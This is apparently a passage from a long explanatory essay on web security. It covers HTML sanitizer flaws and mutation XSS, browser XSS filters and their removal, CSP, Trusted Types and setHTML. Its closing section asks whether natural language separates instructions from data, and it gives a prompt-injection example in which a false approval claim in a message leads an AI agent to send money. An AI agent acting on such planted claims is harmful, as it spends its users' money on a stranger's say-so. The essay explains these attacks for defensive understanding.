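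The surviving sanitizers traded accuracy on harmless input for safety. A sanitizer that builds the wrong parse tree can remove or garble markup that a site meant to permit. For example, sanitize-html deletes everything inside a text box, whereas DOMPurify keeps the contents in encoded form. The similarity scores overstate the damage to ordinary comments because MutaGen produced markup that is unusually hard to parse. Inaccuracy alone does not make a sanitizer safe, since HtmlRuleSanitizer had the lowest similarity score and was among the easiest to bypass.

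The zeros for Loofah and sanitize-html in a random test also don't prove that either is safe. Loofah has no relaxed settings, so only half of the test applied to it. For sanitize-html, Klein and Johns did not turn on the `allowVulnerableTags` option, which makes the sanitizer pointless according to its documentation.

### A clean string in the wrong place

On 20 May 2025 the HTML standard changed so that browsers encode angle brackets inside attributes when they serialize a tree. The change is meant to guard against some mXSS attacks, in which an attribute's value becomes a tag on the second parse (Chromestatus, 2025, *Intent to Ship*). For example, an attribute containing the text `<u>hello</u>` used to come back unchanged and now comes back as `&lt;u&gt;hello&lt;/u&gt;` (Bentkowski, 2025, *HTML spec change*). Scripts that read the attribute's value directly still get the original text.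 Chrome and Firefox adopted the new rule in June 2025.

A sanitizer on a server doesn't benefit automatically, because it uses the serializer that comes with its parser. In March 2026 Fluid Attacks, a security company, reported a flaw in DOMPurify 3.3.1 and demonstrated it on a server with jsdom. OSV's *GHSA-h8r8-wccr-v5f2* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes the cause. DOMPurify parses the input by the ordinary rules and finds a permitted element with a closing tag written inside an attribute, where it is harmless text. The application then places the sanitized string inside another element, and the browser parses the result. Inside six elements, including `noscript` and `iframe`, the parser treats everything as text until it reaches the element's closing tag. It doesn't recognize the attribute, so a matching closing tag there ends the element early,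 and the rest of the attribute becomes markup.

In the same demonstration, the string from DOMPurify was safe inside four other elements, including an ordinary `div`. The round-trip condition held where DOMPurify had parsed the text but failed where the application inserted it. A browser that follows the 2025 rule should have prevented the attack by encoding the angle brackets in the attribute, but jsdom left them unencoded.

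Application developers and DOMPurify share responsibility for the flaw. The advisory mainly tells developers to stop wrapping sanitized strings in new elements and to sanitize as close as possible to the point of insertion. But DOMPurify had a check meant to catch such closing tags, and the list of elements it relied on was missing five, according to *CVE-2026-0540 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

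An earlier version of the list had also lacked a sixth element, `textarea`. OSV's *GHSA-v8jm-5vwx-cfxm* (2026) records that DOMPurify's developers added it in version 3.2.7 but never in the older 2.x series. The other five elements were still missing two releases later, in 3.3.1. As with HTML Purifier, the weak point of this allowlist sanitizer was a denylist that its developers had added to deal with mutations.

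This flaw probably appears more than once in the public record. GitLab's *CVE-2026-0540* (2026) cites a report from Fluid Attacks and gives the same corrected version, 3.3.2, as the March advisory. OSV's *CVE-2026-65914* (2026), published in July, describes the flaw again under a third number. All three ratings are medium, which seems reasonable because few applications have reason to put a stranger's text inside a `noscript` element.

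GitLab's list for DOMPurify contains 21 entries for 2026, and most do not concern mXSS. Seven are about a mode in which DOMPurify cleans an existing tree in place and returns no string. This avoids the round trip, but DOMPurify then has to handle live elements that an attacker may have prepared. In one case it relied on an element's self-reported name, so a script element with a false name stayed in the tree.

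### Script gadgets

Script can still run even if the browser rebuilds exactly the tree that the sanitizer approved, because many sites use JavaScript libraries that search the page for certain text or attributes and act on them. For example, a library might take the contents of an element's tooltip attribute, which the browser and the sanitizer treat as inert text, and display them as HTML when the mouse passes over the element.

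Trusted code already on the page can turn an attacker's harmless-looking markup into script. Lekies, Kotowicz and colleagues (2017) called such code script gadgets in *Code-Reuse Attacks for the Web*. The attack requires no parser mistake and can work even when the round-trip condition holds. Whether an item on an allowlist is harmless therefore depends on which libraries the site has loaded, which the developer of a general-purpose sanitizer can't know.

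Template frameworks are a common source of gadgets. They let developers write an expression between double curly braces, which the framework replaces with the result. An HTML parser treats the braces as ordinary characters. DOMPurify has an option that removes these expressions from untrusted text. According to one of the 2026 advisories in GitLab's list, the option worked when DOMPurify returned a string but not when it returned a tree, so a framework such as Vue 2 could still evaluate an untrusted expression. The fault dated back to version 1.0.10. Two more advisories for the same option followed that year, one for expressions inside template elements and the other for expressions in shadow roots, which are separate trees attached to an element.

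## Why did browsers build in XSS filters and then remove them?

The sanitizers described so far each protected a single website, and many had to guess how a visitor's browser would parse their output. A filter built into the browser could protect visitors to every site, including sites whose owners never fix the flaws, and it would have access to the real parser. Microsoft, Google and Apple all shipped such filters, then decided between 2018 and 2021 to drop them.

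### Comparing the request with the page

The filters targeted reflected XSS. Suppose a shop's search page prints "Results for" followed by the search term. An attacker makes a link to that page with a script as the search term and persuades someone to click it. The browser sends the script to the shop and gets it back as part of the page. The browser has both the request and the page, so it can look for script that appears in both. This doesn't work for stored XSS, because the script is on the server and need not appear in the visitor's request.

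NoScript, an extension for Firefox, added a simpler filter in 2007. It searched outgoing requests with regular expressions (patterns for matching text) and removed anything that looked like an attack before sending them. Because this could also remove harmless text, NoScript asked users whether to send the request again unfiltered. In *Precise client-side protection against DOM-based Cross-Site Scripting*, Stock, Lekies and colleagues (2014) considered asking reasonable for NoScript's security-minded users but not for the general public.

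Microsoft wanted a filter that asked no questions. Hansen (2008), in *XSSFilter in Internet Explorer 8.0*, promised protection from "the vast majority of real world XSS attacks". David Ross, who designed the filter, explained its workings in MSRC's *IE 8 XSS Filter Architecture / Implementation* (2008), a post on the blog of Microsoft's security response team:

1. When a visitor arrives from another site, the filter searches the request for patterns typical of attacks, such as a script tag with a source address.
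2. For each match, it writes a signature, which is a new pattern for what the server might send back. In the signature for a script tag, letters, digits and angle brackets stay as they are. Any other character becomes a wildcard that matches up to ten characters or none, because servers often drop or change punctuation.
3. It searches the returned page for each signature. If it finds none, the page loads unchanged.
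4. If it finds one, it changes a character in the page. In a script tag, for example, it replaces the "r" of "script" with `#`, so the browser no longer recognizes the tag. The rest of the page loads, and a bar tells the user about the change.

### Filters that read the page before the parser did

Bates, Barth and Jackson (2010), in *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters*, examined the Internet Explorer 8 filter, NoScript and another Firefox extension called noXSS. They found ways around all three. Although these filters ran inside the browser, they examined the page or the request before the HTML parser had processed anything, so they had to imitate the parser. Each imitation contained a mistake:

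- The Internet Explorer filter did not decode UTF-7, a character encoding that can write an angle bracket as a series of ordinary characters. If a page did not declare its encoding, an attacker could make the browser read it as UTF-7. CERT had warned about mismatched encodings a decade earlier.
- NoScript did not take into account that a slash can separate the attributes in a tag.
- noXSS mishandled links whose address was code if the attacker had written part of the address in HTML's character codes.

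Filters that imitate the browser more closely are slower. noXSS included an entire JavaScript parser and made pages load 14% more slowly. The Internet Explorer filter caused no measurable delay, but it was crude and flagged even script inside a text box, which the browser only displays. To reduce such false alarms, Microsoft had the filter ignore requests to a site that came from the site's own pages. Attackers could exploit this by injecting a link that covered the whole page, so that when the visitor clicked on it, the request appeared to come from the site itself.

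### Edits that opened holes in safe sites

When the filter missed an attack, the site was no worse off than it would have been without a filter, but the filter's edits could do new damage. Ross had seen this risk in 2008. If the filter replaced quotation marks, an attacker could make it replace one that the page needed, and the text inside the quotation marks might then run as code.

Ross avoided quotation marks, but David Lindsay and Eduardo Vela Nava found a less obvious way for the filter's edits to enable XSS. As Ross recounts in Microsoft's *Creating XSS*, an attacker's text could be harmless inside a properly quoted attribute until the filter edited the page. Microsoft changed the filter in January and March 2010. That April, researchers at a security conference showed that it still created vulnerabilities in Google, Wikipedia, Twitter and Microsoft's own Bing, according to The Register's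 *Microsoft preps fix for IE 8 flaw that makes safe sites unsafe* (2010). Microsoft scheduled a third change for June. Ross said real-world examples of the remaining attack had been hard to find.

Bates and colleagues call the problem parse tree divergence. After the filter edits a page, the browser builds a different tree from the one the site's author intended, and data can end up where code belongs. The site cannot easily prevent this, because its sanitizing was correct for the page it sent. Google, YouTube and Blogger therefore used a response header, an instruction that a server sends with a page, to turn off the Internet Explorer filter for their visitors.

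Problems with Microsoft's filter continued for years. Masato Kinugawa showed that it could create security holes by replacing a dot with `#` in a part of the page where the rule should not have applied. In December 2015 Microsoft changed the replacement character to `^`, which stopped Kinugawa's attacks but made another one possible. Kinugawa's *Abusing XSS Filter* (2016) describes the new attack, which worked on one of Google's domains and earned a reward of more than $3,000. Microsoft fixed that flaw in June 2016.

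### A filter behind the parser

Bates and colleagues proposed putting the filter between the HTML parser and the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs scripts. There the filter examines the finished parse tree and doesn't have to imitate the parser. It can also stop a script by not passing it to the engine, so it never edits the page's text and cannot cause parse tree divergence. They built this filter, the XSS Auditor, for WebKit. Google turned it on by default in Chrome 4 in 2010, and it caused no measurable slowdown.

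To estimate the Auditor's coverage, they drew 330 reports at random from a public database of XSS flaws. Of these, 76 led to dead pages, 87 described flaws that the sites had already fixed, and 22 were not XSS. That left 145 working vulnerabilities, all reflected. The attacker could insert text between tags in 55.9% of them, break out of an attribute in 38.6%, and supply a link address containing code in 2.1%. These three types, 96.5% of the total, were in scope for the Auditor. In the other 3.5%, the attacker's text landed inside an existing script.

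The 96.5% is the share of flaws that Bates and colleagues classified as "in scope", meaning that they had designed the Auditor to stop every exploit of that kind of flaw. They didn't test whether it did, so the figure is not a rate of blocked attacks. The database also favored flaws that automated scanners find easily. Bates and colleagues admitted they had little assurance that the Auditor missed nothing, and fully expected researchers to find more gaps. But they thought the gaps would be programming errors, which automatic browser updates could repair.

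### How the XSS Auditor checked a page

Stock and colleagues describe the algorithm as it stood in 2014, in slightly simplified form:

1. When the browser starts to parse a complete page, the Auditor decodes the address and body of the request. When a script inserts a fragment of HTML into an existing page, the Auditor stays off.
2. It checks whether the request contains an angle bracket or a quotation mark, single or double. If there are none, it assumes that no attack is under way and skips the remaining steps.
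3. In each tag, it looks for attributes that run code and for addresses that are themselves code. It rebuilds the text of the attribute, shortens it to at most 100 characters, cuts it again at certain punctuation, and searches the request for the result. If it finds a match, it deletes the attribute's value or substitutes a harmless address.
4. It checks 18 further attributes on 11 kinds of element, such as the source address of an external script. For most of these, it first checks that the name of the tag also appears in the request.
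5. For each block of script written directly in the page, it searches the request for the contents. If it finds them, it replaces them with nothing.

In the shop example, the search term contains angle brackets, so the Auditor stays on. When the parser reaches the injected script in the results list, the Auditor finds the same code in the request, so the JavaScript engine receives an empty script.

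The Auditor could determine exactly which parts of a page would run as script, but it could not determine where a script came from, because servers do not mark which characters they copied from the request. Matching text in the request and the page suggested copying but did not prove it, and most of the Auditor's later problems came from relying on these matches.

### Attacks that the comparison missed

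Stock and colleagues collected 1,602 real DOM-based vulnerabilities on 958 domains. They used a program to generate an attack for each one, tailored to the flaw and to the Auditor's known weaknesses. The attacks got past the Auditor for 73% of the vulnerabilities, affecting 81% of the domains.

Some attacks bypassed the Auditor's checks. A page can pass text to the JavaScript engine without using the HTML parser, where the Auditor ran. Scripts also often insert fragments through `innerHTML`, which Google had stopped checking because the checks slowed some applications down. Hostile text could also come from the browser's storage or another window, in which case the latest request did not contain it.

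In other attacks, the Auditor did make the comparison but found no match:

- The page's own code supplied the name of a tag or attribute and the attacker supplied only the rest, so the complete piece was not in the request.
- The page added text of its own after the attacker's, and the Auditor could not reliably separate the two.
- The page inserted the attacker's text in two places, and the finished script ran from one to the other, with some of the page's own text in the middle.
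- The site changed the text before using it. A single altered character could be enough.

Stock and colleagues found 13 ways to defeat the matching, even though bug hunters had been studying the Auditor for years. They concluded that comparing strings is inherently imprecise and that adding more checks would not fix the imprecision.

The 73% overstates how badly the Auditor did its job, because its developers designed it to stop reflected XSS. *XSS Auditor*, the Chromium Projects' documentation from Chrome's open-source project, puts DOM-based attacks out of scope. Stock and colleagues suspected that some reflected attacks would succeed for the same reasons, but left testing this for later work. Google's own experience in 2018 is more damaging. Vela Nava, by then a security engineer at Google, said colleagues had reviewed three months of internal XSS bugs that triggered the Auditor and found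 a bypass for every one, according to Security Boulevard's *Google plans to remove XSS Auditor used for detecting XSS vulnerabilities* (2019). Vela Nava did not say how many bugs there were. Script gadgets also defeated the Auditor in 13 of the 16 JavaScript frameworks that researchers tested in 2017.

DOM-based XSS happens entirely inside the browser, so the browser can track where text came from instead of inferring it. Stock and colleagues modified Chromium to mark and track each character that an attacker could control. Marked text could become a value in a script, such as a number or a string, but never a command. When they tested this on pages from the 10,000 most popular sites, it broke a function on 50 sites, and in 22 of those cases the blocked code was exploitable. However, the method cannot follow text through a website's server, so they regarded string comparison as a necessary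 evil for reflected XSS.

### Disabling a page's own security code

An attacker can also cause a match on purpose. Many pages load a script that protects them, and anyone can read its tag in the page's source. The attacker copies the tag into a link to the page. When someone opens the link, the filter finds the same script in the request and in the page, treats it as an injection, and disables it. This attack, called an induced false positive, requires no XSS flaw in the site.

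Bates and colleagues used the method against Facebook in Internet Explorer 8. Facebook let third-party applications run inside its pages and used a style sheet to confine each one to a rectangle. Internet Explorer could run scripts embedded in style rules, so its filter checked style sheets too. Once the filter had disabled Facebook's style sheet, an application could cover the page with a fake login form that appeared under Facebook's address.

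The Auditor left style sheets alone, but an attacker could still use it to disable scripts. Bates and colleagues knew this, but they were thinking mainly of scripts that stop other sites from displaying a page inside a frame, which attackers could already defeat in other ways. Later examples were more serious. In a hacking competition in 2019, a researcher known as terjanq attacked a page that used its own script to check untrusted markup. The Auditor would not block that script, because it came from the same domain as the page, but it did block a cryptographic library that the script depended on. The check failed and the injected code ran, terjanq told The Daily Swig (*Researcher demonstrates how filter-by-default can introduce further problems for user security*).

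### Learning a page's contents from the filter's reaction

A filter can prevent such selective removal by blocking the whole page. But an attacker who can detect the block gains information from it.

Suppose a bank's page includes a script containing the customer's account number. The same-origin policy stops other sites from reading it, but an attacker's site can load the bank's page in a frame and put a guess at the script's text in the URL. If the guess is right, the filter finds the same text in the URL and the page and blocks the page; otherwise the page loads as usual. *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (2018), a post by Eric Lawrence of Microsoft on the blog text/plain, explains how the attacker can tell whether the page was blocked. Browsers let a site count the frames inside another site's page, and a blocked page has none. The attacker can then repeat this with other guesses.

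The attack works only on pages that meet certain conditions. According to the Chromium Projects, Chrome's developers closed most of the known ways to detect a block, but oddities in the same-origin policy might leave others open.

### From editing to blocking and back

Chrome at first removed the suspicious script and showed the rest of the page. In October 2016 Google engineer Mike West proposed, in a notice tracked on Chromestatus, that Chrome block the whole page by default. He called selective filtering "in some ways the worst of all possible worlds", because attackers could use it to disable scripts on pages whose owners suspected nothing. His colleague Artur Janc added that Google had turned on full-page blocking for most of its own applications years earlier. In a few places where it had forgotten to, edits by Internet Explorer's filter had created XSS flaws.

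Most other site owners who had made a choice agreed. A month earlier, a participant in the discussion had scanned the top million websites and found 56,784 that sent the header controlling the filter. About 93% of those set the filter to block, and 3% turned it off.

Blocking became the default in Chrome 57. According to Braun, it emerged in November 2018 that a framing site could recognize Chrome's error page, because the page triggered the same event twice. This reopened the information leak, so Chrome's developers went back to editing pages instead of blocking them, and users received the change with version 74 in April 2019. Terjanq pointed out that this did not close every leak and brought back the attacks that had led to blocking.

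### The case for a second line of defense

The filters' defenders never presented them as a substitute for fixing websites. Bates and colleagues warned developers not to rely on a filter but recommended that every browser include one, because many large sites never fix all their XSS flaws. Microsoft's *Statistical Validation of the IE8 XSS Filter* described the feature as defense in depth against common attacks. Even terjanq called the Auditor's blocking mode a great protector of vulnerable websites, at least until the leaks were discovered.

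Google could do without a filter more easily than most sites. When Janc suggested in October 2016 that XSS filters were nearing their end, West (2016) replied that Google turning the Auditor off for its own pages was very different from the Auditor doing more harm than good on most pages. In early figures from a test version of Chrome, about 94.5% of page views were of pages that had not changed the Auditor's setting. Presumably many of those sites had little other protection.

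A second line of defense helps less when attackers adapt to it. A filter can stop someone who reuses an old attack unchanged. But Lawrence notes that attackers can test their work against a filter before they release it, while Chrome's users waited about six weeks for a new version and Internet Explorer's users waited at least a few months. Researchers published bypasses throughout these years. MBSD (2016), a Japanese security company, lists examples from 2009 to 2015 and says that most of those considered in scope had been fixed. Chrome's developers logged bypasses as ordinary bugs rather than security flaws.

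Nobody seems to have measured how many real attacks the filters stopped. In October 2016, the Auditor removed script from about three in every million page views in a development version of Chrome. That figure includes false alarms as well as attacks, and it leaves out the attacks the Auditor missed. Vela Nava said in 2018 that Google had found no evidence that the Auditor stopped any XSS. The Auditor also made it hard for Google's security engineers to explain to developers why they should fix a bug when the browser reported that it had stopped the attack.

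### The removals

Microsoft was the first to remove its filter. An update to Edge in April 2018 accidentally reversed one of the filter's rules, so that it checked navigation within a site and ignored navigation between sites. According to Lawrence's post on text/plain, the team working through the resulting bug reports concluded that the filter's drawbacks had long outweighed its benefits. It could address only one of four classes of XSS attack, and its regular expressions could take several seconds to run at worst. Microsoft announced the removal that July and pointed to newer standards such as Content Security Policy, which lets a site tell the browser which scripts it may run. PortSwigger's *XSS protection disappears from Microsoft Edge* notes that a researcher had used Edge's filter to get around such a policy earlier that year. Firefox never had a built-in filter because its developers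 had decided it was not worth the effort.

At Google, the security team had proposed retiring the Auditor, but Chrome's security team had turned the idea down. It changed course in July 2019. Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave five reasons:

- There were many bypasses.
- The Auditor stopped some legitimate sites from working.
- Once it detected something, there was nothing good to do.
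- It leaked information from one site to another.
- Fixing all the leaks had proven difficult.

The third reason sums up the years of switching between editing and blocking, since editing let attackers disable scripts and blocking let them learn what a page contained. A more accurate matching algorithm would have reduced bypasses and accidental false alarms, but it would not have solved this problem. When an attacker copies a script from the page into the request, the match is correct, but the conclusion that the server copied the script from the request is wrong. West approved the removal and wrote, "I wish we could have made this work". Chrome's developers disabled the Auditor on 5 August 2019 and removed its code for version 78.

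WebKit kept the Auditor for two more years. In September 2021, Fulgham announced on behalf of Apple that WebKit would remove it within weeks (*Intent to Remove*, 2021). Fulgham called it "a great idea in its day" but said the burden of maintaining it now far outweighed its "small (perhaps nonexistent) benefit".

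## What does the web now rely on besides cleaning strings?

The browser filters had to judge from text alone whether someone was attacking, and attackers could exploit that judgment. Browser makers and large websites now favor measures that limit in advance what a stranger's text can do in a given place. These measures treat harmless and hostile text the same way, so they don't need to recognize an attack.

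### Parameterized queries

The clearest example is the parameterized query, the standard defense against SQL injection. To look up a customer's orders, a shop's program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`

The database parses this command without the name, so the name can't change what the command does. The program supplies the name separately, and the database only compares it with the entries in the customer column, so nobody has to maintain a list of dangerous names. The apostrophe in a name like O'Brien is harmless here, though it could cut the value short in a command built by joining strings. If someone enters a database command as the name, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds no orders.

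A placeholder can stand only for a value. If visitors can choose which column to sort by, the program has to write that part of the command itself, usually by picking the column from a fixed list. Developers can also ignore placeholders and keep joining strings.

Similarly, scripts in the browser can set an element's text through the `textContent` property, and for ordinary elements the browser displays that text without parsing it as markup. But a server sends a page as one string, so it has to encode the text it inserts.

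### Templates that encode for the context

Encoding has to match the place where the text will go, and a developer who does it by hand can easily choose the wrong kind or forget it. Many template systems therefore do it automatically. Take a template for a link to a reader's website:

`<a href="{{site}}" title="{{name}}">{{name}}</a>`

The template system works out the context of each gap before filling it. It encodes the name for a quoted attribute in one place and for ordinary text in the other, and it checks that the web address is not code. Google tells developers to use templates like this instead of building HTML by joining strings.

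The web framework Angular treats every value in a template as untrusted and runs its own sanitizer on any value the template inserts as HTML. But an application can bypass these checks, call the browser's functions directly, or include another library that calls them, as Wang, Guðmundsson and Kotowicz point out in *Adopting Trusted Types in Production Web Frameworks to Prevent DOM-Based Cross-Site Scripting*.

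### Content Security Policy

Content Security Policy (CSP) is meant for cases in which an attacker has already managed to inject something. The site sends a policy in a response header, and the browser checks each script against it before running the script. In the version that Google (2020) describes, every script tag must carry a secret value, called a nonce. The server picks a new random value for each page it sends:

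`Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-k7Qx2'`

`<script nonce="k7Qx2" src="menu.js"></script>`

The browser blocks any script tag in the page's HTML that lacks the value. An attacker who hides a script tag in a comment can't supply the value, however cleverly they wrote the script, because the server chooses it after the comment is posted.

Mozilla, which began work on CSP in 2009, concedes that too few sites adopted it to protect the long tail of the web. To adopt CSP, existing sites need significant architectural changes and continuous review by security experts. For example, an attribute that runs code on a click has no place for a nonce, so developers have to move that code into separate scripts. Many pages also load scripts that load further scripts. Weichselbaum (2019), in *Securing Web Apps with Modern Platform Features*, recommends the `strict-dynamic` setting, which lets a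 script with a valid nonce load others.

A site can instead allow scripts only from listed hosts, but its safety then depends on everything those hosts serve. Script gadgets can get around both kinds of policy, because the code that turns the attacker's markup into script belongs to the site and has permission to run. CSP mostly restricts what executes, so an injected paragraph of false information still appears on the page.

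In *Trusted Types*, a progress report from Google, Kotowicz (2021) writes that CSP is also poorly suited to DOM-based XSS. In these attacks, the hostile text often travels a route that the site's developers built on purpose. Kotowicz cites research on `eval`, which runs a string as code. In that research, 70% of the web applications used `eval` in their own code and 78% used it through third-party code. Sites therefore tend to permit `eval` in their policies, so an attacker's string can still reach it.

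### Trusted Types

A page's scripts can pass text to around 60 browser functions that may run it as code, the best known of which is `innerHTML`. Google first dealt with these functions in its own codebase by replacing them with safe ones that accept only special types of value. If a developer passes an ordinary string, the program does not compile. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Bangert, 2021) describes this approach.

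Trusted Types put a similar check into the browser, where it also covers code that the compiler never saw. Wang and colleagues explain how a site uses them:

1. The developer writes a policy, which is a function that takes a string and returns an object of the type TrustedHTML. The policy might run the string through DOMPurify and permit only bold, italic and quoted text.
2. The site turns on enforcement with a line in its Content Security Policy.
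3. When a script assigns something to `innerHTML`, the browser checks the type. It accepts a TrustedHTML object and throws an error if it gets a plain string.

Two other types do the same for program code and script addresses. Even a harmless greeting causes an error if it arrives as a plain string, so developers are likely to discover a missing check during testing. Security reviewers can also concentrate on the policies instead of tracing every string through the application.

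By July 2021 Google enforced Trusted Types on more than 130 services, and Kotowicz reports no DOM-based XSS in any of them. This is Google's account of its own project, and it covers a fairly short period. Some old code was still allowed to create trusted values without a proper check, so DOM-based XSS remained possible there. Google also examined confirmed DOM-based flaws that outsiders had reported through its reward program, and estimated that Trusted Types would have prevented at least 61% of them.

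The remaining flaws came from HTML sanitizers, an old template framework called AngularJS, and the old code with special permission. A footnote in Kotowicz's report attributes more than half of the root causes of DOM-based XSS in the period to bugs in HTML sanitizers. This probably means more than half of the remaining flaws, because Trusted Types could have prevented 61% of all the reported flaws and they do not prevent sanitizer bugs. In that case, sanitizers caused about a fifth of the total, which is still a lot for a company with Google's security staff.

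Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the browser does not check whether a policy is effective. A developer could write one that approves every string, which would stop the errors without protecting users. *Trust Me If You Can*, a 2024 study of how developers cope with Trusted Types, notes that in theory developers only have to create a proper sanitizer. The record of hand-written sanitizers suggests that many developers will get this wrong.

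Other projects have found the change manageable, at least where one team controls the code. An automated tool found 108 violations in the nearly one million lines of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Three quarters were trivial to fix, and the editor has enforced Trusted Types since January 2021. Facebook's main application had a long tail of violations. In mid-2021, only about 3% of page views in Chrome involved a page that set the relevant policy. Browser support was one obstacle, but web.dev's *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest* (2026) reports that all major browser engines now support Trusted Types.

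### Why setHTML returns no string

The browser's new built-in sanitizer, the HTML Sanitizer API, addresses the weak point that Trusted Types leave open. Its main function is `setHTML`. A developer who wants to show a comment writes one line:

`commentBox.setHTML(comment)`

Frederik Braun, one of the Sanitizer API's designers, explains in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* that the page has to parse DOMPurify's output string again, which is how mutation XSS arises.

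Even a single parse needs to take place in the right context. A table cell makes sense inside a table but not inside a `div`, as web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* notes, so a sanitizer that receives only a string has to guess. Braun considered a function that would take the destination as a second input and return clean text. But a developer could still put that text somewhere else, so the designers settled on a function with no return value. It works in three steps:

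1. The browser parses the text as the contents of the element that will hold it.
2. It removes whatever the settings do not permit from the resulting tree.
3. It replaces the element's old contents with that tree.

The browser never serializes the tree, so the tree it checks is the one that ends up on the page. Alfy (2026) argues that the maintainers of a library such as DOMPurify must constantly keep up with browser releases, whereas a sanitizer inside the browser matches the parser by definition. DOMPurify can also return a tree, but few sites use that option, according to Searchlight Cyber's *Two Bypasses for Chrome's Sanitizer API* (2026).

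Developers can give `setHTML` their own list of permitted elements and attributes, but it should still remove scripts, frames and attributes that run code, even if the list permits them. Digital Matters' *setHTML and the HTML Sanitizer API* (2026) adds that the default settings also remove comments and `data-*` attributes, in which sites store information for their own scripts. Removing these attributes should disable some script gadgets, though developers can permit the attributes again. A separate function, `setHTMLUnsafe`, does not guarantee the removal of scripts, frames or attributes that run code.

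Firefox 148 was the first browser to ship the finished Sanitizer API, in February 2026. Chrome for Developers (2026) announced it for Chrome 146 on 10 March, and Edge has it too. Chrome had released an earlier version years before and then withdrawn it, according to Chromestatus. Safari still lacked the API's `setHTML` method on 20 November 2026, according to Digital Matters. The developers of WebKit, Safari's engine, support the proposal, but Lee's (2025) request to build it, *Implement Sanitizer API*, was still open in April 2026. Sites therefore need DOMPurify or something like it for Safari users.

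Developers may also need a sanitizer library on the server. A developer named Hong objects that servers receive, store and send out most untrusted HTML, and that a function returning a string would have let developers retire a whole category of packages. Without it, they still rely on libraries that may parse HTML differently from the browser. The objection is fair, but the visitor's browser would still have to parse the server's string again, and the designers wanted to eliminate that second parse.

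### Bypasses since the release

Within months, researchers had found ways around `setHTML` in Chrome. Searchlight Cyber describes two, both in Chrome 146. Neither involved mutation XSS. The browser had built the right tree, but the sanitizer misjudged a value inside it:

- Animated drawings can change the address of a link after the page has loaded, so the sanitizer looked for animations that target this attribute. It compared the attribute's name with two forbidden spellings, while the drawing code also accepted a variant of one of them.
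- The sanitizer used the browser's own address parser to find links and forms that run code. If the parser considered an address invalid, the sanitizer left it alone, because the browser would not normally open it. In one situation, another part of the browser rewrote the invalid address into a valid one.

Google's developers fixed the animation flaw by making the sanitizer use the drawing code's parser for attribute names. Both fixes were in Chrome's public source code by 3 March but didn't reach users until Chrome 147 on 7 April. Anyone who read the code in the meantime could have worked out the flaws, as Searchlight Cyber's researcher did with the address flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7939 chromium-browser* (2026) lists another script injection flaw in the Sanitizer API, which Google rated medium severity and fixed in Chrome 148.

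Alfy's "by definition" is therefore too strong. A browser contains many parsers besides the one for HTML, and the sanitizer has to agree with each of them about any value it lets through. Still, each of these mistakes had a specific fix, and an automatic browser update delivers such fixes to every site at once, whereas each site has to install a new version of DOMPurify when it has a flaw.

Browser makers have also made things safer for sites that still pass strings around. Chrome and Firefox follow the 2025 rule that browsers encode angle brackets in attributes, and web.dev's *New to the web platform in June* (2025) also lists it for the test version of Safari 26.

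### Enforcement in the consumer

A traditional sanitizer has to predict how another program will interpret its output. With most of the alternatives, the program that interprets the text also enforces the rule. The database keeps the value out of the command (parameterized queries), and the browser blocks disallowed scripts (CSP), rejects plain strings (Trusted Types) or cleans the parsed tree (`setHTML`). Contextual templates are a partial exception, because they run in the site's own code and have to get the browser's rules right.

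This works because databases and browsers can keep data distinct from code while they process the text. A database can receive values separately from the query, and a browser can check a script's nonce or a value's type before it runs anything. Some designs for AI agents separate data from commands in a similar way, but they use ordinary software around the language model to do it.

Even after enforcement moves, someone still has to judge what the policy should say or which tags a comment may contain. `setHTML` itself includes a small denylist, and the animation flaw was a gap in that list.

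### How common XSS still is

XSS ranked first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), as it had the year before. SQL injection rose from third to second, although parameterized queries have long been available. MITRE based the ranking on 39,080 publicly catalogued flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025).

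The ranking probably reflects how widespread XSS is more than how much damage each flaw does. MITRE counts only seven XSS flaws and four SQL injection flaws in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Operating system command injection accounts for 20, according to figures compiled by Joe, a participant in a mailing-list discussion of the ranking. All three weaknesses have been in the ranking since 2009.

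Google, by contrast, wrote in a submission to NIST, the US standards agency, that its approach had brought the remaining rate of such vulnerabilities close to zero. About a dozen full-time security engineers maintain the safe libraries and review the exceptions for more than ten thousand developers. But Google keeps most of its code in one main repository and can require everyone to use the same libraries, while most of the web has no central authority that could do this.

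WordPress, which lets anyone add themes and plugins, is more typical. Its release of 28 October 2026 contained 12 security fixes, eight of which address stored XSS by Digital Matters' count. WordPress has long had a server-side sanitizer for posts. `setHTML` could help where a theme's scripts fetch a comment and insert it into the page, but it doesn't sanitize HTML that the server has already put there.

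## Is there a boundary between instructions and data in natural language?

A browser can block a stranger's script because the HTML standard defines which characters open a script element. Developers whose sanitizer gets this wrong can look up the correct rule in the standard.

English has a grammar too, but its form for commands, the imperative, doesn't reliably mark instructions. People often give commands without it and often use it for other purposes. If nothing else in the text marks instructions either, a sanitizer for natural language has no definition of what to remove.

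### What people do with sentences

Speech-act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin founded and John Searle developed, studies what people do by speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains that the theory separates an utterance's content from its force. "You will be home by ten" has the same content whether it is a prediction or a parent's order, but the force differs.

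*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) uses the standard example from speech act theory, "Can you pass the salt?" It is literally a question about ability, but the speaker is requesting the salt. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives an example of an even less direct request, in which someone says "The music is too loud" to get another person to turn it down.

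An AI agent that reads mail and web pages will meet sentences like these all the time:

- A recipe consists mostly of imperatives. An agent that summarizes it should carry out none of them, but if the user asks the agent to order what the recipe calls for, the recipe determines what it buys.
- A news report quotes a police officer's order to leave a square. The order is real, but the newspaper is not giving it to its readers.
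- "Could you send me the report?" is a question in form and a request in force.
- "The bill is due on Friday" states a fact. An agent that lists deadlines should add it to the list, while an agent with orders to pay bills on time should make a payment.
- "The department head has approved this refund" also states a fact, but it may be false. If the agent believes it, the money goes out.

The last example comes from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026). A filter that deletes instructions would leave the example unchanged.

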